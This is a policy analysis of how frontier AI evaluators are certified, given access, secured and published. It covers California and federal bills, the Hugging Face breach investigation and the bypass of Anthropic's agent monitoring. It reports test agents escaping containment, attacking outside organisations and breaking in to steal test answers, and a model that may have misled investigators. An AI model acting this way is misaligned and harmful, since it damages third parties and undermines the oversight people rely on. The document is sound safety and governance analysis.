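SB 813, AB 1405 and the FRONTIER Act do not require an evaluator to show that it can contain a model, monitor it during a test, stop a run or warn people who may be affected. California's provision on cybersecurity lapses comes closest. That term usually refers to letting intruders in, but the state agency could interpret it to also cover agents getting out, as they did in the accidents of 2026. The FRONTIER Act lets developers impose security rules on outside evaluators, but only to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

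The federal bill might protect a careless evaluator. A licensed organisation would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The wording does not clearly exclude an evaluator whose own badly contained test let the model cause the disaster, although the drafters presumably had in mind one that honestly failed to spot a danger. The immunity would not cover smaller accidents, because the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

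California's ban on unregistered audits would have covered none of the 2026 accidents. OpenAI ran its own tests, Anthropic ran its tests on a partner's machines, and AISI is part of a foreign government. Irregular supplied Anthropic's test environment, but this did not make it an auditor of Anthropic's controls.

The FRONTIER Act would subject OpenAI and Anthropic to more scrutiny, since both presumably exceed its highest threshold. A licensed evaluator would have to assess how well they managed catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which plausibly includes tests. After a "critical safety incident", such as the loss of control of a model, the government could also order an extra assessment. However, the break-in at Hugging Face did far less than $1 billion in damage, so a licensed evaluator might have considered such behaviour outside its remit unless it saw the behaviour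 as a warning of something worse. Although an outsider would review the developer's policies, the staff running the tests would not have to prove that they could run them safely.

California could add safe conduct to its criteria without a new law, because SB 813 sets only minimum criteria. Its agency could ask applicants for a written risk assessment procedure, evidence that their emergency shutdown works and a list of past incidents. These criteria would still apply only to outside organisations that chose to seek designation. To cover in-house tests, a law would have to apply the requirement to the work itself, for example by banning anyone without a safety certificate from removing a model's safeguards and then giving it hacking tools.

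### The investigation at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, which took six days instead of the planned two. With about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages to examine, the investigators relied on OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. The Next Web reports that OpenAI provided the model access, worth about $400,000, for free.

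The free access was a smaller problem than the investigators' reliance on the model. Most of these schemes let a company pay its evaluator, and credits spent on the investigation did not reward the investigators for a favourable conclusion. But a version of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture". Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report for METR, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because AI had done so much of the reading. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge criticised the use of "unproven and currently flawed tools" to make up for a lack of human time.

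Existing independence rules would not clearly prevent this. AB 1405 forbids auditors from evaluating their own work and restricts their financial and employment ties, but it does not specifically forbid them from using the audited company's model to interpret the evidence. A certification scheme could require investigators to use a different developer's model or to check a random sample by hand. For example, if people read 300 randomly chosen messages and found none that GPT-5.6 Sol had misreported, they could be 95% confident that it had misreported less than about 1% of all the messages, which could still be 700. A sample of this size would reveal widespread distortion but could easily miss a few messages that the model had deliberately concealed.

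Paying for such work independently would be expensive. At the same price, 25 investigations would use up the roughly $10 million that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation will receive this year. A government could instead charge all large developers a fee and pay investigators from a common fund, so that no investigator depended on the company it was investigating. The FRONTIER Act already includes a fee on large developers, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

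Evaluators also depend on developers for access. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of licensing, describes METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as small groups that rely on whatever access they can negotiate to survive. Redwood may be in a stronger position. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a Redwood author writes that losing the group's official relationships with developers would be a "bummer" but would not threaten its existence. A certifying body could ask every evaluator how much of its work would end if a particular developer stopped cooperating, which might reveal more about the evaluator's independence than a list of its shareholders would.

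Redaction terms also matter, because if a company can delete passages from an investigator's report, readers cannot tell whether it did so to protect security or to hide something embarrassing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would publish a redacted version of its evaluator's report and explain the redactions, while the government could obtain the full text. Officials who thought a redaction went too far could ask for a review, which the Under Secretary would have to complete within 30 days. Anthropic's June framework would have the evaluator publish its own opinion of whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. This would help readers more directly, because the evaluator knows what the missing passages contain.

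### Arguments for and against certification

Developers that choose their own evaluators may prefer lenient ones, and outsiders cannot easily tell which evaluators are lenient. Citizen Portal reports that the head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405, compared registered AI auditors to the accountants who check companies' financial statements. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the checking of AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc, which supporters of a formal profession hope to change.

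The case for certification is stronger for hazardous tests. The maintainers and companies that agents attacked in 2026 had no say in who ran the tests and no way to inspect the safeguards. Lawsuits do little to correct an evaluator that narrowly avoids causing harm, because nobody has suffered a loss. A certifying body could suspend the evaluator after a near miss and require changes before it resumed work.

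#### Too few evaluators

A strict scheme could leave developers with very few evaluators to hire. The UK Government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, but presumably most of them don't test whether a model can help make a biological weapon. If only one or two organisations were licensed, the regulator might hesitate to revoke either licence, since every large developer would depend on them.

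The FRONTIER Act partly allows for a shortage of licensed evaluators. Its assessment requirement would begin a year after the government licensed the first organisation able to take on a client. Licensed evaluators could hire specialists as subcontractors, who would have to meet the same obligations. Congress's audit office would report every year on the number of licensed organisations, their capacity and the barriers to entry. But if no applicant qualified, the requirement would never begin, so developers might benefit from licensing standards that were impossible to meet.

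Provisional certification could bring in new evaluators without treating them as proven. For example, an organisation with little experience could run tests with written questions, or agent tests on an isolated network, while an established evaluator supervised. It would receive full certification only after inspectors had examined its environment and watched it stop a live run. Provisional status should expire after a fixed period, because an evaluator that could keep renewing it would have little reason to meet the full standard.

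#### Excluding independent researchers

Independent researchers often find problems that official evaluators miss, and a licensing requirement could make their work illegal. AB 1405 is unlikely to do this because its ban covers only compliance audits and its fees cannot exceed the reasonable cost of running the registry. A general licence for dangerous capability evaluations would be much more restrictive. A university group that wanted to test a freely available model might need approval designed for a company with dozens of staff.

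A licence could avoid most of this harm by applying only to tests above a certain level of hazard. Researchers would need approval to remove safeguards from an unreleased model and give it internet access, but not to ask a public model questions. A threshold based on the researcher's employer or qualifications would be easier to administer, but it would exempt AISI and the developers, where the accidents happened.

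Researchers also need protection from the companies whose models they test. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts at a workshop called for standard practices and legal protection for outside evaluators. Such protection could stop a developer from suing a researcher who broke its terms of use in good faith to look for a danger. It should not excuse a researcher whose agent attacks an unrelated company, because that company never agreed to take part. The FRONTIER Act would give immunity only to licensed organisations, which would leave independent researchers unprotected and might concentrate evaluation in a few approved firms.

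#### Industry influence

Developers have the most relevant expertise, so regulators will consult them on the criteria. SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. Competitors have some reason to object to rules that favour a rival, but they would all benefit from undemanding evaluators. Trade associations opposed the bill, which is weak evidence that its June draft did not simply serve the industry. However, the final version omitted the commission and the advanced standards.

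Commercial dependence creates a similar risk after certification. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator could lose its licence for being lenient, but it could also lose a client for being strict. Whether the threat of losing the licence outweighs the threat of losing the client depends on how often the government investigates. Officials could better resist industry pressure if they chose the evaluator, but the bill generally leaves that choice to the developer. The industry has also complained about outside evaluators. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a critic of an earlier draft of the bill warned that its "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk.

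#### Immature methods

The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging an AI auditor's work, and argued that poor audits by registered firms would create distrust. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) agrees that it is very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. The opinion piece in the Washington Examiner supports licensing despite this, arguing that a market for licensed evaluators would attract the money and talent to develop better tests. That may be true in the long run, but a regulator deciding whom to license now would still lack those tests.

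The objection is much weaker against certifying safe conduct. No one can yet confirm that an evaluator has drawn out everything a model can do, but an inspector can find out in an afternoon whether a test machine can reach the internet. Inspectors can also trigger an alarm to see who responds, and check whether stolen credentials stop working after staff revoke them. The schemes in California and Congress omit such checks and concentrate on the qualities that are hardest to measure.

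#### The accident at AISI

AISI had public funding, expert staff and no model to sell, and its agents still attacked real people and organisations. It would almost certainly have qualified for a certificate based on reputation, competence or independence. This is a good reason to doubt the existing schemes' criteria, but a weaker reason to doubt certification in general, because an inspector with a checklist for safe conduct could have asked why the agents had open internet access and who was monitoring them.

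Government evaluators would also need an outside inspector, since a certificate AISI issued to itself would add nothing to its own judgement. The inspector would have to inspect them again whenever a much more capable model arrived, because a certificate issued when AISI first allowed internet access would have relied on the same judgement, which was outdated by July 2026.

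## Controlling access to models, test sets and methods

Even competent, certified evaluators have to handle dangerous material, which may include logins for a model without safeguards, answers to questions about viruses, and prompts that get past a developer's filters. Contracts between developers and evaluators set most of the rules for this material. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, found no shared international standard. However, US export controls are legally binding and already limit who may take part in some biological tests.

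### What a leak would allow

Some leaks do lasting damage, while the owner can partly contain others.

| Material | What someone could do with it | What the owner could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Login for a model without safeguards | Get help that the public version would refuse | Cancel the login |
| The model's weights | Run and retrain the model indefinitely | Almost nothing |
| Dangerous test questions and answers | Learn from them, train a model on them, or train a model to pass the test | Write a new test, though the old answers would remain useful to an attacker |
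| Elicitation methods | Draw dangerous help from the same model or a similar one | Block the method on its own service, but not on models that people have downloaded |
| Developer's secrets, such as training methods and filter settings | Build a rival model or find ways around the filters | Change the filters, though rivals would keep what they had learned |

Careless access control can expose as much as theft. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model without properly restricting access to the files, and the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Stolen credentials are a more common danger. In 2025, attackers stole access tokens from a chatbot that businesses had connected to their Salesforce accounts and used them to extract large volumes of customer data.

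Hurel and colleagues cite both cases, but neither involved a dangerous capability evaluation. They also acknowledge that some of the threats they list are hypothetical. There is little public evidence on how often evaluators leak material. The model under test may also try to steal the answers, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face to look for them. Evaluators must therefore keep the answers from the model as well as from outsiders.

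### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators. At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators have "black-box" access, meaning they send prompts and read the answers. They can also use a helpful-only version, read the model's written reasoning and turn the safety filters on or off. AL2 adds "grey-box" access, which lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. At AL3, or "white-box" access, they can inspect and change the model's internal calculations. Developers would also share more documents at each level, up to full internal test reports and transcripts at AL3.

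Deeper access can produce much better evidence. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. An evaluator who can see the probability of each word in the answer can multiply those probabilities to calculate the rate from a single pass. This works only for an answer the evaluator can write out in advance, but it saves a lot of time on a short test.

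The same probabilities can expose the developer's secrets, because researchers have used them to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Fine-tuning also leaves the evaluator with a method that an attacker could use. White-box methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting missed in open models. But as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model, so their value there was uncertain.

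The proposal suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones, and AL3 where the release decision depends on the result. Developers would therefore expose their most dangerous models the most. This makes sense if overlooking a dangerous ability would do more harm than a leak, provided security improves along with access. Developers can keep the weights on their own servers and let evaluators run approved tools remotely, or have them work on site.

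Even a low level of access can be dangerous. An evaluator with AL1 access to a helpful-only model cannot see inside it, but could ask it for help with a cyberattack. The levels measure how much an evaluator can learn about a model, so a contract also needs to specify which version the evaluator will use and with which safeguards.

A longer test is usually more thorough, but it also gives an attacker more time to steal and use a login. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving outside evaluators adequate access, and the code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

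### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access would contribute to each kind of harm. They drew on three workshops in late 2025 and separate consultations, involving 39 experts in all. Google supported the project. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. "Medium" means the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and "low" means it helps only a little or indirectly. A dash marks a combination they considered not applicable. The full matrix also covers stolen credentials and the use of a model to cause harm, which they call weaponisation.

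| What the evaluator can use | Stealing the model | Rebuilding its abilities | Altering the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Model internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | – |
| Model internals, with changes allowed | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | High |
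| Settings, such as standing instructions | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Tools and outside connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The ratings can help a developer choose protections. If an evaluator can change the model's internals, one high risk is that access continues after the test, so the login should expire automatically. If an evaluator can only read the internals, theft and accidental exposure matter more, and the developer could provide an environment from which nobody can export files. Hurel and colleagues also recommend checking an evaluator's security before granting access and requiring it to destroy the data afterwards.

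The matrix is a less reliable guide to public danger. Hurel and colleagues rate test data and results as one of the two least risky kinds of access overall, with a low contribution to weaponisation. That may be right for an ordinary benchmark, but a leaked set of expert answers about a dangerous virus could help an attacker who never gains access to the developer's model. Evaluators should therefore rate a test set separately, according to what an attacker could learn from it.

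Hurel and colleagues also treat credential theft inconsistently. They list it among the risks of giving evaluators tools and outside connections, which can include login tokens, but they mark it as not applicable to that kind of access in the matrix. They call the ratings indicative and expect to revise them. They also left out open models, government evaluators and harm that a model causes on its own initiative, so the matrix would not have covered AISI's July accident.

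### Evaluators inside the company

A developer can give outside evaluators access to sensitive material inside the company instead of sending it to them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes arrangements in which evaluators get access to internal systems, staff and documents much as employees do. The first took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could disguise agents' activity and route it around the monitoring. It called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

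On-site work does not guarantee deep access. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's promise includes ongoing access.

Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar work. If a developer refused a request for more, it would have to give a reason. In return, evaluators would accept strict handling terms:

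- They would use company laptops with only the permissions they need, and the company would log their activity.
- The company could vet them, escort them in sensitive areas and seat them away from unrelated work.
- They would sign non-disclosure agreements and follow limits on taking copies off site.
- Company lawyers could review their notes, or a third party could hold them.
- They would wait for a set period before joining a competitor.

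Several of these terms have precedents in bank supervision. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms with read-only access to a bank's systems. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. A waiting period is useful because an evaluator can remember a training method without copying a file, although a developer's own employees may be free to take the same knowledge straight to a rival.

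The rule on notes is the hardest to get right. If company lawyers read everything an evaluator writes, the company can find out which problems the evaluator suspects before the investigation is finished. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control over notes could undermine an assessment's independence. A neutral third party could hold the notes instead and check them only for hazardous or confidential details, which would protect the material with less risk to the investigation. The agreement should also legally protect good-faith testing within the agreed scope.

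### Hashed answer keys

Evaluators who want many developers to use a test without seeing the answers can publish the questions with hashed answers. A hash function turns text into a string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, but nobody can practically recover the text from the string. Websites use hashing to check passwords without storing them.

Suppose a question asks for the name of a chemical. The evaluator combines the question with the correct answer, hashes the result and publishes a string such as "9c41e7" (real hashes are much longer). A developer asks its model the question, hashes the model's answer in the same way and compares the strings. If they match, the model was right; otherwise, the developer learns only that this answer was wrong. Several experts can also answer the question separately and send in their hashes, so that whoever compiles the test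 can check that they agree without seeing the answer.

The weakness is that anyone can guess an answer and check it against the hash. An attacker needs at most two attempts for a yes-or-no question and four for a multiple-choice question with four options. For the chemical, the attacker could hash every name on a list of 20,000. Evaluators can choose a slow hash function, but this may not help enough. If each hash took a minute on one processor core, checking the whole list would take about 14 days on one core and 20 minutes on 1,000. A language model could shorten the search by putting the most likely names first. Including the question in the hash forces the attacker to start again for each question, but does not make any single answer harder to guess.

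Hashing also requires exact answers. "Sulfuric acid" and "sulphuric acid" produce different hashes, so evaluators cannot use the method to mark a long explanation of why an experiment failed. Hashing works much better for capture-the-flag tests, where the answer can be a long random string that nobody could guess. A model that found the hashes of such answers would gain nothing from them. However, hashing leaves the questions visible and cannot stop a developer from lying about its score.

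### Secure environments for dangerous data

When a test needs a large amount of dangerous data, evaluators can work in a secure research environment. They send their code to the data, and only results that pass a check can leave. Health researchers already study patient records this way, for example through OpenSAFELY in England.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose such environments for the two highest of five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which would classify new data about viruses by what an AI model could learn from it. BDLs are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

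| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main conditions for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | None; monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with activity logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive outside them or evade detection | Confirmed identity and a physical security key |
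| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause severe disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use, and a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Screening in advance, and a secure environment with the strictest monitoring |

For example, an evaluator might want to know whether a biological model can predict which virus variants escape immunity. The laboratory measurements needed to check its predictions could fall under BDL-4. The evaluator would send the model and a scoring program into the secure environment, where the program would compare the predictions with measurements for 500 variants. A reviewer would check the output, and the evaluator would receive only an accuracy score, without ever seeing the measurements.

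Repeated questions can still reveal the data. If an evaluator learns that the average measurement is 2.000 for all 500 variants and 1.998 for 499 of them, subtracting the totals gives 2.998 for the missing one. The reviewer must therefore compare each request with earlier ones and refuse to release results for groups that are too similar to those already requested. If the evaluator trains a model on the data, the model may also contain the dangerous knowledge, so Bloomfield and colleagues would forbid users to export the weights of models trained on the most hazardous material.

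Testing a closed model this way is harder because the environment must protect the data from the evaluator and the developer's weights from the data's owner. Specialised hardware can hide information during a calculation, but Bloomfield and colleagues warn that reliably masking sensitive data throughout a research project may be very difficult or impossible. Running large models in a secure environment would also be expensive, so they want Congress to fund a shared one.

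#### Whether limits on data would work

There is some evidence that withholding data limits what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, and the model did poorly on tasks about human viruses. When other researchers trained it further on human viruses, it became better at predicting variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. These results support controls on data, but they also show that someone who obtains the data can undo a developer's precaution.

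The proposal would not cover data that is already public. Its higher levels are based on the assumption that models need laboratory measurements to learn the most dangerous skills, yet some models already predict from genetic sequences alone how well viruses will replicate and spread. If that approach keeps improving, the lower levels may need stricter controls.

Critics worry more about the harm to science. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concluded that keeping large amounts of data out of AI training was impractical and more likely to hinder research. This objection is weaker against a narrow scheme, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that the scheme's designers want most biological data to stay open. A blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), suggests that the levels might have restricted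 much of the early research on how mutations affected the virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a significant outbreak, but this would help only if officials recognised the outbreak quickly.

The proposal covers data for training AI models, and its levels do not mention test questions. Evaluators could still use similar levels for test sets and keep only the most dangerous part of each set in a secure environment.

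### Export controls on biological tests

US export controls restrict access partly by nationality. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that two sets of rules can apply to a biological evaluation. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover technology with both civilian and military uses, including proprietary information about producing certain pathogens and toxins. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military technology, including biological agents designed or modified for use as weapons.

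Under both sets of rules, an American who shares controlled information with a foreign colleague exports it to that colleague's country, even if both work in the same US office. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rules exempt published information, but confidential test results generally do not qualify. A model may also combine published facts into something new that the rules control.

Suppose an American, a Briton and a South African are testing a model together in San Francisco, and it gives the American detailed, unpublished instructions for producing a toxin. If only the EAR applies, the American can probably show the answer to the Briton without a licence, because Britain belongs to the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Showing it to the South African would probably require a licence. If the answer falls under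 ITAR, the American would need government authorisation to show it to either colleague.

Getting permission can take a month or more, while developers often want evaluations finished within weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers must therefore delay a release, exclude foreign experts or risk breaking the law. Many leading biosecurity specialists are not American, so excluding them could make a test less likely to find a dangerous ability. The EAR also forbid Americans to provide services they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think this rule should not apply to good-faith testing, but they want the government to say so, because researchers may fear prosecution for getting dangerous answers from a model.

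Export controls may hinder safety testing, but the extent is uncertain. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the controls were an obstacle to safety testing and asked for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. However, OpenAI has a commercial interest in faster approvals, and Bloomfield and colleagues do not identify an evaluation that the rules delayed or weakened. Developers can already apply for permission that covers named foreign partners for several years, though this would help more with a permanent team than with an expert needed at short notice.

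Export controls may also encourage testing. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, by Khawam and Schnabel, argues that a developer is probably responsible if its public model gives controlled information to a foreign user. Their employer, the Law Reform Institute, tested models from four leading American developers with straightforward questions. Every model produced information that ITAR would probably control in at least one category of military technology. This suggests that developers cannot safely assume that a model trained largely on public data will produce only exempt information. It does not show that the models could help make a biological weapon, because the institute did not name the categories or build anything to check the answers.

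Developers also face this risk when foreign employees use unreleased models without safeguards. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence companies already use. These plans include staff screening, training, activity logs and regular audits, much like the terms for embedded evaluators.

Bloomfield and colleagues want the government to go further and exempt approved organisations from case-by-case licensing for these tests. To qualify, an organisation might have to screen its staff, keep records for inspection and work only with people from low-risk countries. The exemption would still depend partly on nationality, but it would add checks on how people handle the information. Current export rules do not require those checks when an evaluation team is entirely American.

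## Deciding which results to publish

After a test, the evaluator has to decide what to disclose. Besides publishing everything or nothing, it can publish a summary that gives the finding without the details behind it, delay the details until a set date or event, or redact particular passages. It can also collect the redacted passages in a restricted annex for named readers, such as a government institute.

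### What each output gives away

| Output | What the public gains | What an attacker gains | A reasonable compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Evidence of how capable a model is | A hint about which model to use | Publish it, if necessary after a delay until release |
| Threshold crossed | A warning that current safeguards may be too weak | Confirmation that a goal is achievable | Name the kind of danger in a summary and leave out the route |
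| Worked attack | Proof that the danger is real, and a chance to fix it | Instructions | Tell those affected first, and publish after a fix if one is possible |
| Test set | The means to check and repeat the test | Answers to learn from or train a model on | Publish harmless examples and put the rest in a restricted annex |
| Elicitation method | A way to judge how hard the evaluator tried | A way to get the same help from similar models | Describe the effort and redact the prompts |

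Scores are the easiest results to release. If a model answers 60% of expert virology questions correctly, a health ministry can use that figure to judge how worried to be, but an attacker who reads it still has to get the answers out of the model.

Delaying publication of a worked attack is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time to prepare a defence. The maker of a web browser can fix a flaw within weeks, after which publishing the details does less harm and helps other programmers avoid the same mistake. Nobody can issue a quick fix for a new way to make a virus more transmissible, so those details may be nearly as dangerous in five years as they are today. Publishing only a summary, or putting the details in a restricted annex, is better in that case than delaying publication.

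Elicitation methods are harder to handle because a score means little unless readers know whether the evaluator spent an afternoon or a month trying to bring out the ability. An evaluator can give the number of attempts, the computing budget and the type of training without publishing any prompts. But comparing methods can show an attacker which one to copy, for example if a report gives a score of 20% for ordinary prompting and 60% after a named kind of fine-tuning.

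### The case for openness

In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped start ARC Evals, argued that sharing information about what models can do significantly reduces the risk from AI, even if it also attracts investment. This information included test tasks, results, accounts of models' strengths and weaknesses, and small improvements in agent design that evaluators could not easily separate from the results. ARC Evals had just described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without releasing transcripts or details of its agents. Christiano thought it should eventually share considerably more.

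Christiano weighs the better understanding that comes from publishing results against the faster progress it may cause. He argues that developers who underestimate their models spend too little on security, and that even a cautious developer may wrongly assume its model cannot tell a test from the real world. Governments also respond largely to evidence of what models can do. As for faster progress, the people pushing hardest for it already know the models well and learn the least from a public report. Christiano estimated that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration, but called this a wild guess.

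He also thought acceleration did less harm than it appeared to. He guessed that if better agents sped up AI progress by one day in 2023, progress would slow by half a day later, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He valued a day when models are very powerful at two or more ordinary days, since more people would then be working on the risks and would have more realistic systems to study. If such a day is worth two ordinary days, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost in 2023. If progress slowed by only a fifth of a day later, which is within the range he considered reasonable, the gain would be worth only 0.4 ordinary days.

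Part of Christiano's argument for publishing assumed that developers were neglecting agents, which they now sell as major products. A report on agents is therefore unlikely to use up many easy improvements early. The case against publishing is also weaker now, because investors already know that agents matter. The larger limitation is that Christiano was writing mainly about the risk of AI taking control from people. His reasons support publishing scores and descriptions of what models can do, but they give little support to publishing a worked attack, because a government would learn much less from it than a criminal would.

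#### The STREAM standard

Openness about scores is of little use if reports leave out how the evaluator produced them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks, and asks for information under six headings:

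- the threat that the test is relevant to, which results would confirm or rule out the dangerous ability, and an example question with a response;
- the number and type of questions, and how the evaluator marked the answers;
- the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the elicitation methods;
- the results, with their uncertainty and the number of runs;
- how people performed on the same test, or why no human comparison was feasible;
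- the conclusions, what would prove them wrong, and any notable disagreement about them.

Much of the information readers need to interpret a test result would not help an attacker. If a model answers half the questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 65% on a 40-question test, but from about 45% to 55% on a 400-question test. Publishing the number of questions therefore helps readers spot a weak test without revealing anything about biology. The same is true of describing changes to a familiar test. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it turned a multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols into open-ended questions. That made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can interpret such a score only if the developer documents the change.

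Other items on the list are riskier to publish. An example question may contain hazardous knowledge. Results under alternative test conditions, which STREAM also asks for, can show an attacker which elicitation method worked. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers omit sensitive details from the public report and give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute. The report should then include a statement from that party.

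This arrangement depends on what the third party checks. STREAM addresses only the quality of reporting, so a developer could follow it perfectly while describing a poor test. Readers learn very little from a statement that an institute received the missing pages. The statement would be much more useful if it listed what the institute examined, whether it repeated any of the work and whether the omitted details changed its view of the conclusion. Even a full report may not allow replication, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, because the test may have used a private version of the model.

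### The case for restriction

Some AI safety researchers take the opposite view to Christiano's and want most AI research shared only among trusted colleagues. They believe that building a superintelligent system is easier than building a safe one, and that far more people and money are going into building superintelligence than into making it safe. Most safety research helps with both. A method for understanding what happens inside a model, for example, also helps developers make the model stronger. Publication therefore tends to help the larger and better-funded group more, and safety work falls further behind even when each paper makes only a small difference. These researchers concede that the private channels their approach requires barely exist.

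Critics reply that useful ideas are harder to find than this assumes. They say researchers produce far more ideas than anyone can try, and that most leading developers ignore an idea until they see strong evidence that it works. They also think fear of publishing stops people from thinking clearly about AI, and that nobody has a principled way to decide who counts as trusted.

The first of these replies is less reassuring about evaluations than about research in general. If knowledge of which ideas work is scarce, a careful evaluation supplies it. A suggestion that some style of prompt might improve hacking ability is one of thousands, but a report that it doubled a model's score over 500 attempts shows developers and attackers where to put their effort. The restrictive view is therefore too broad as a rule for all AI research, but it is fairly convincing for elicitation methods that evaluators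 have tested and found effective.

#### Review before publication

A government could enforce restrictions by requiring researchers to submit work before they publish it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists this among 28 ways to check that countries are keeping to an international halt on developing superintelligence. Organisations doing high-risk research would send their results to the treaty's inspectors, who would check that the work was not prohibited, perhaps using automated classifiers to save time. Researchers might also have to register their plans in advance.

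American law has two precedents for restricting publication. The Atomic Energy Act classifies information about nuclear weapon design by default, no matter who produces it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the government to block publication of patent applications that affect national security. Computer scientists, by contrast, often post their code publicly as they work.

Scher's proposal concerns a halt that no country has agreed to, not the management of evaluation reports. A similar review could cover a narrow class of these reports, such as those containing worked attacks or tested elicitation methods for unreleased models. Scher warns that officials could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and any wider system would carry that danger. For instance, a government could hold up an embarrassing report on a weakness in its own systems.

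### Whether others would find it anyway

Both sides are guessing how soon someone else would rediscover a withheld result. If that would happen soon, withholding the result causes little delay. The history of prompting models to reason step by step partly supports each side. According to Christiano, people discovered the technique independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI had discussed it even earlier. Yet it did not spread widely until much later, partly because few people had access to GPT-3 and partly because the technique did not yet work very well. Secrecy could not have kept the idea from a determined group, but the lack of convincing published evidence slowed everyone else down.

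The amount of computing power needed to produce a result also matters. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight high-end AI chips to develop. Small groups can therefore rediscover many methods, and a government would struggle to detect them. But practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which will fail takes much more computing power. A large developer that publishes such findings gives smaller groups information they could not get with their own computing power.

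An attack is also likely to stay secret for less time when more groups are searching for it. Suppose each group has a 10% chance of finding a certain attack in any month. One group has a 47% chance of finding it within six months (1 − 0.9⁶). If five groups search independently, the chance that at least one finds it in that time is 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰). An evaluator should therefore consider which groups might find the attack, since one that a rival laboratory would discover within months may stay out of a criminal gang's reach for much longer.

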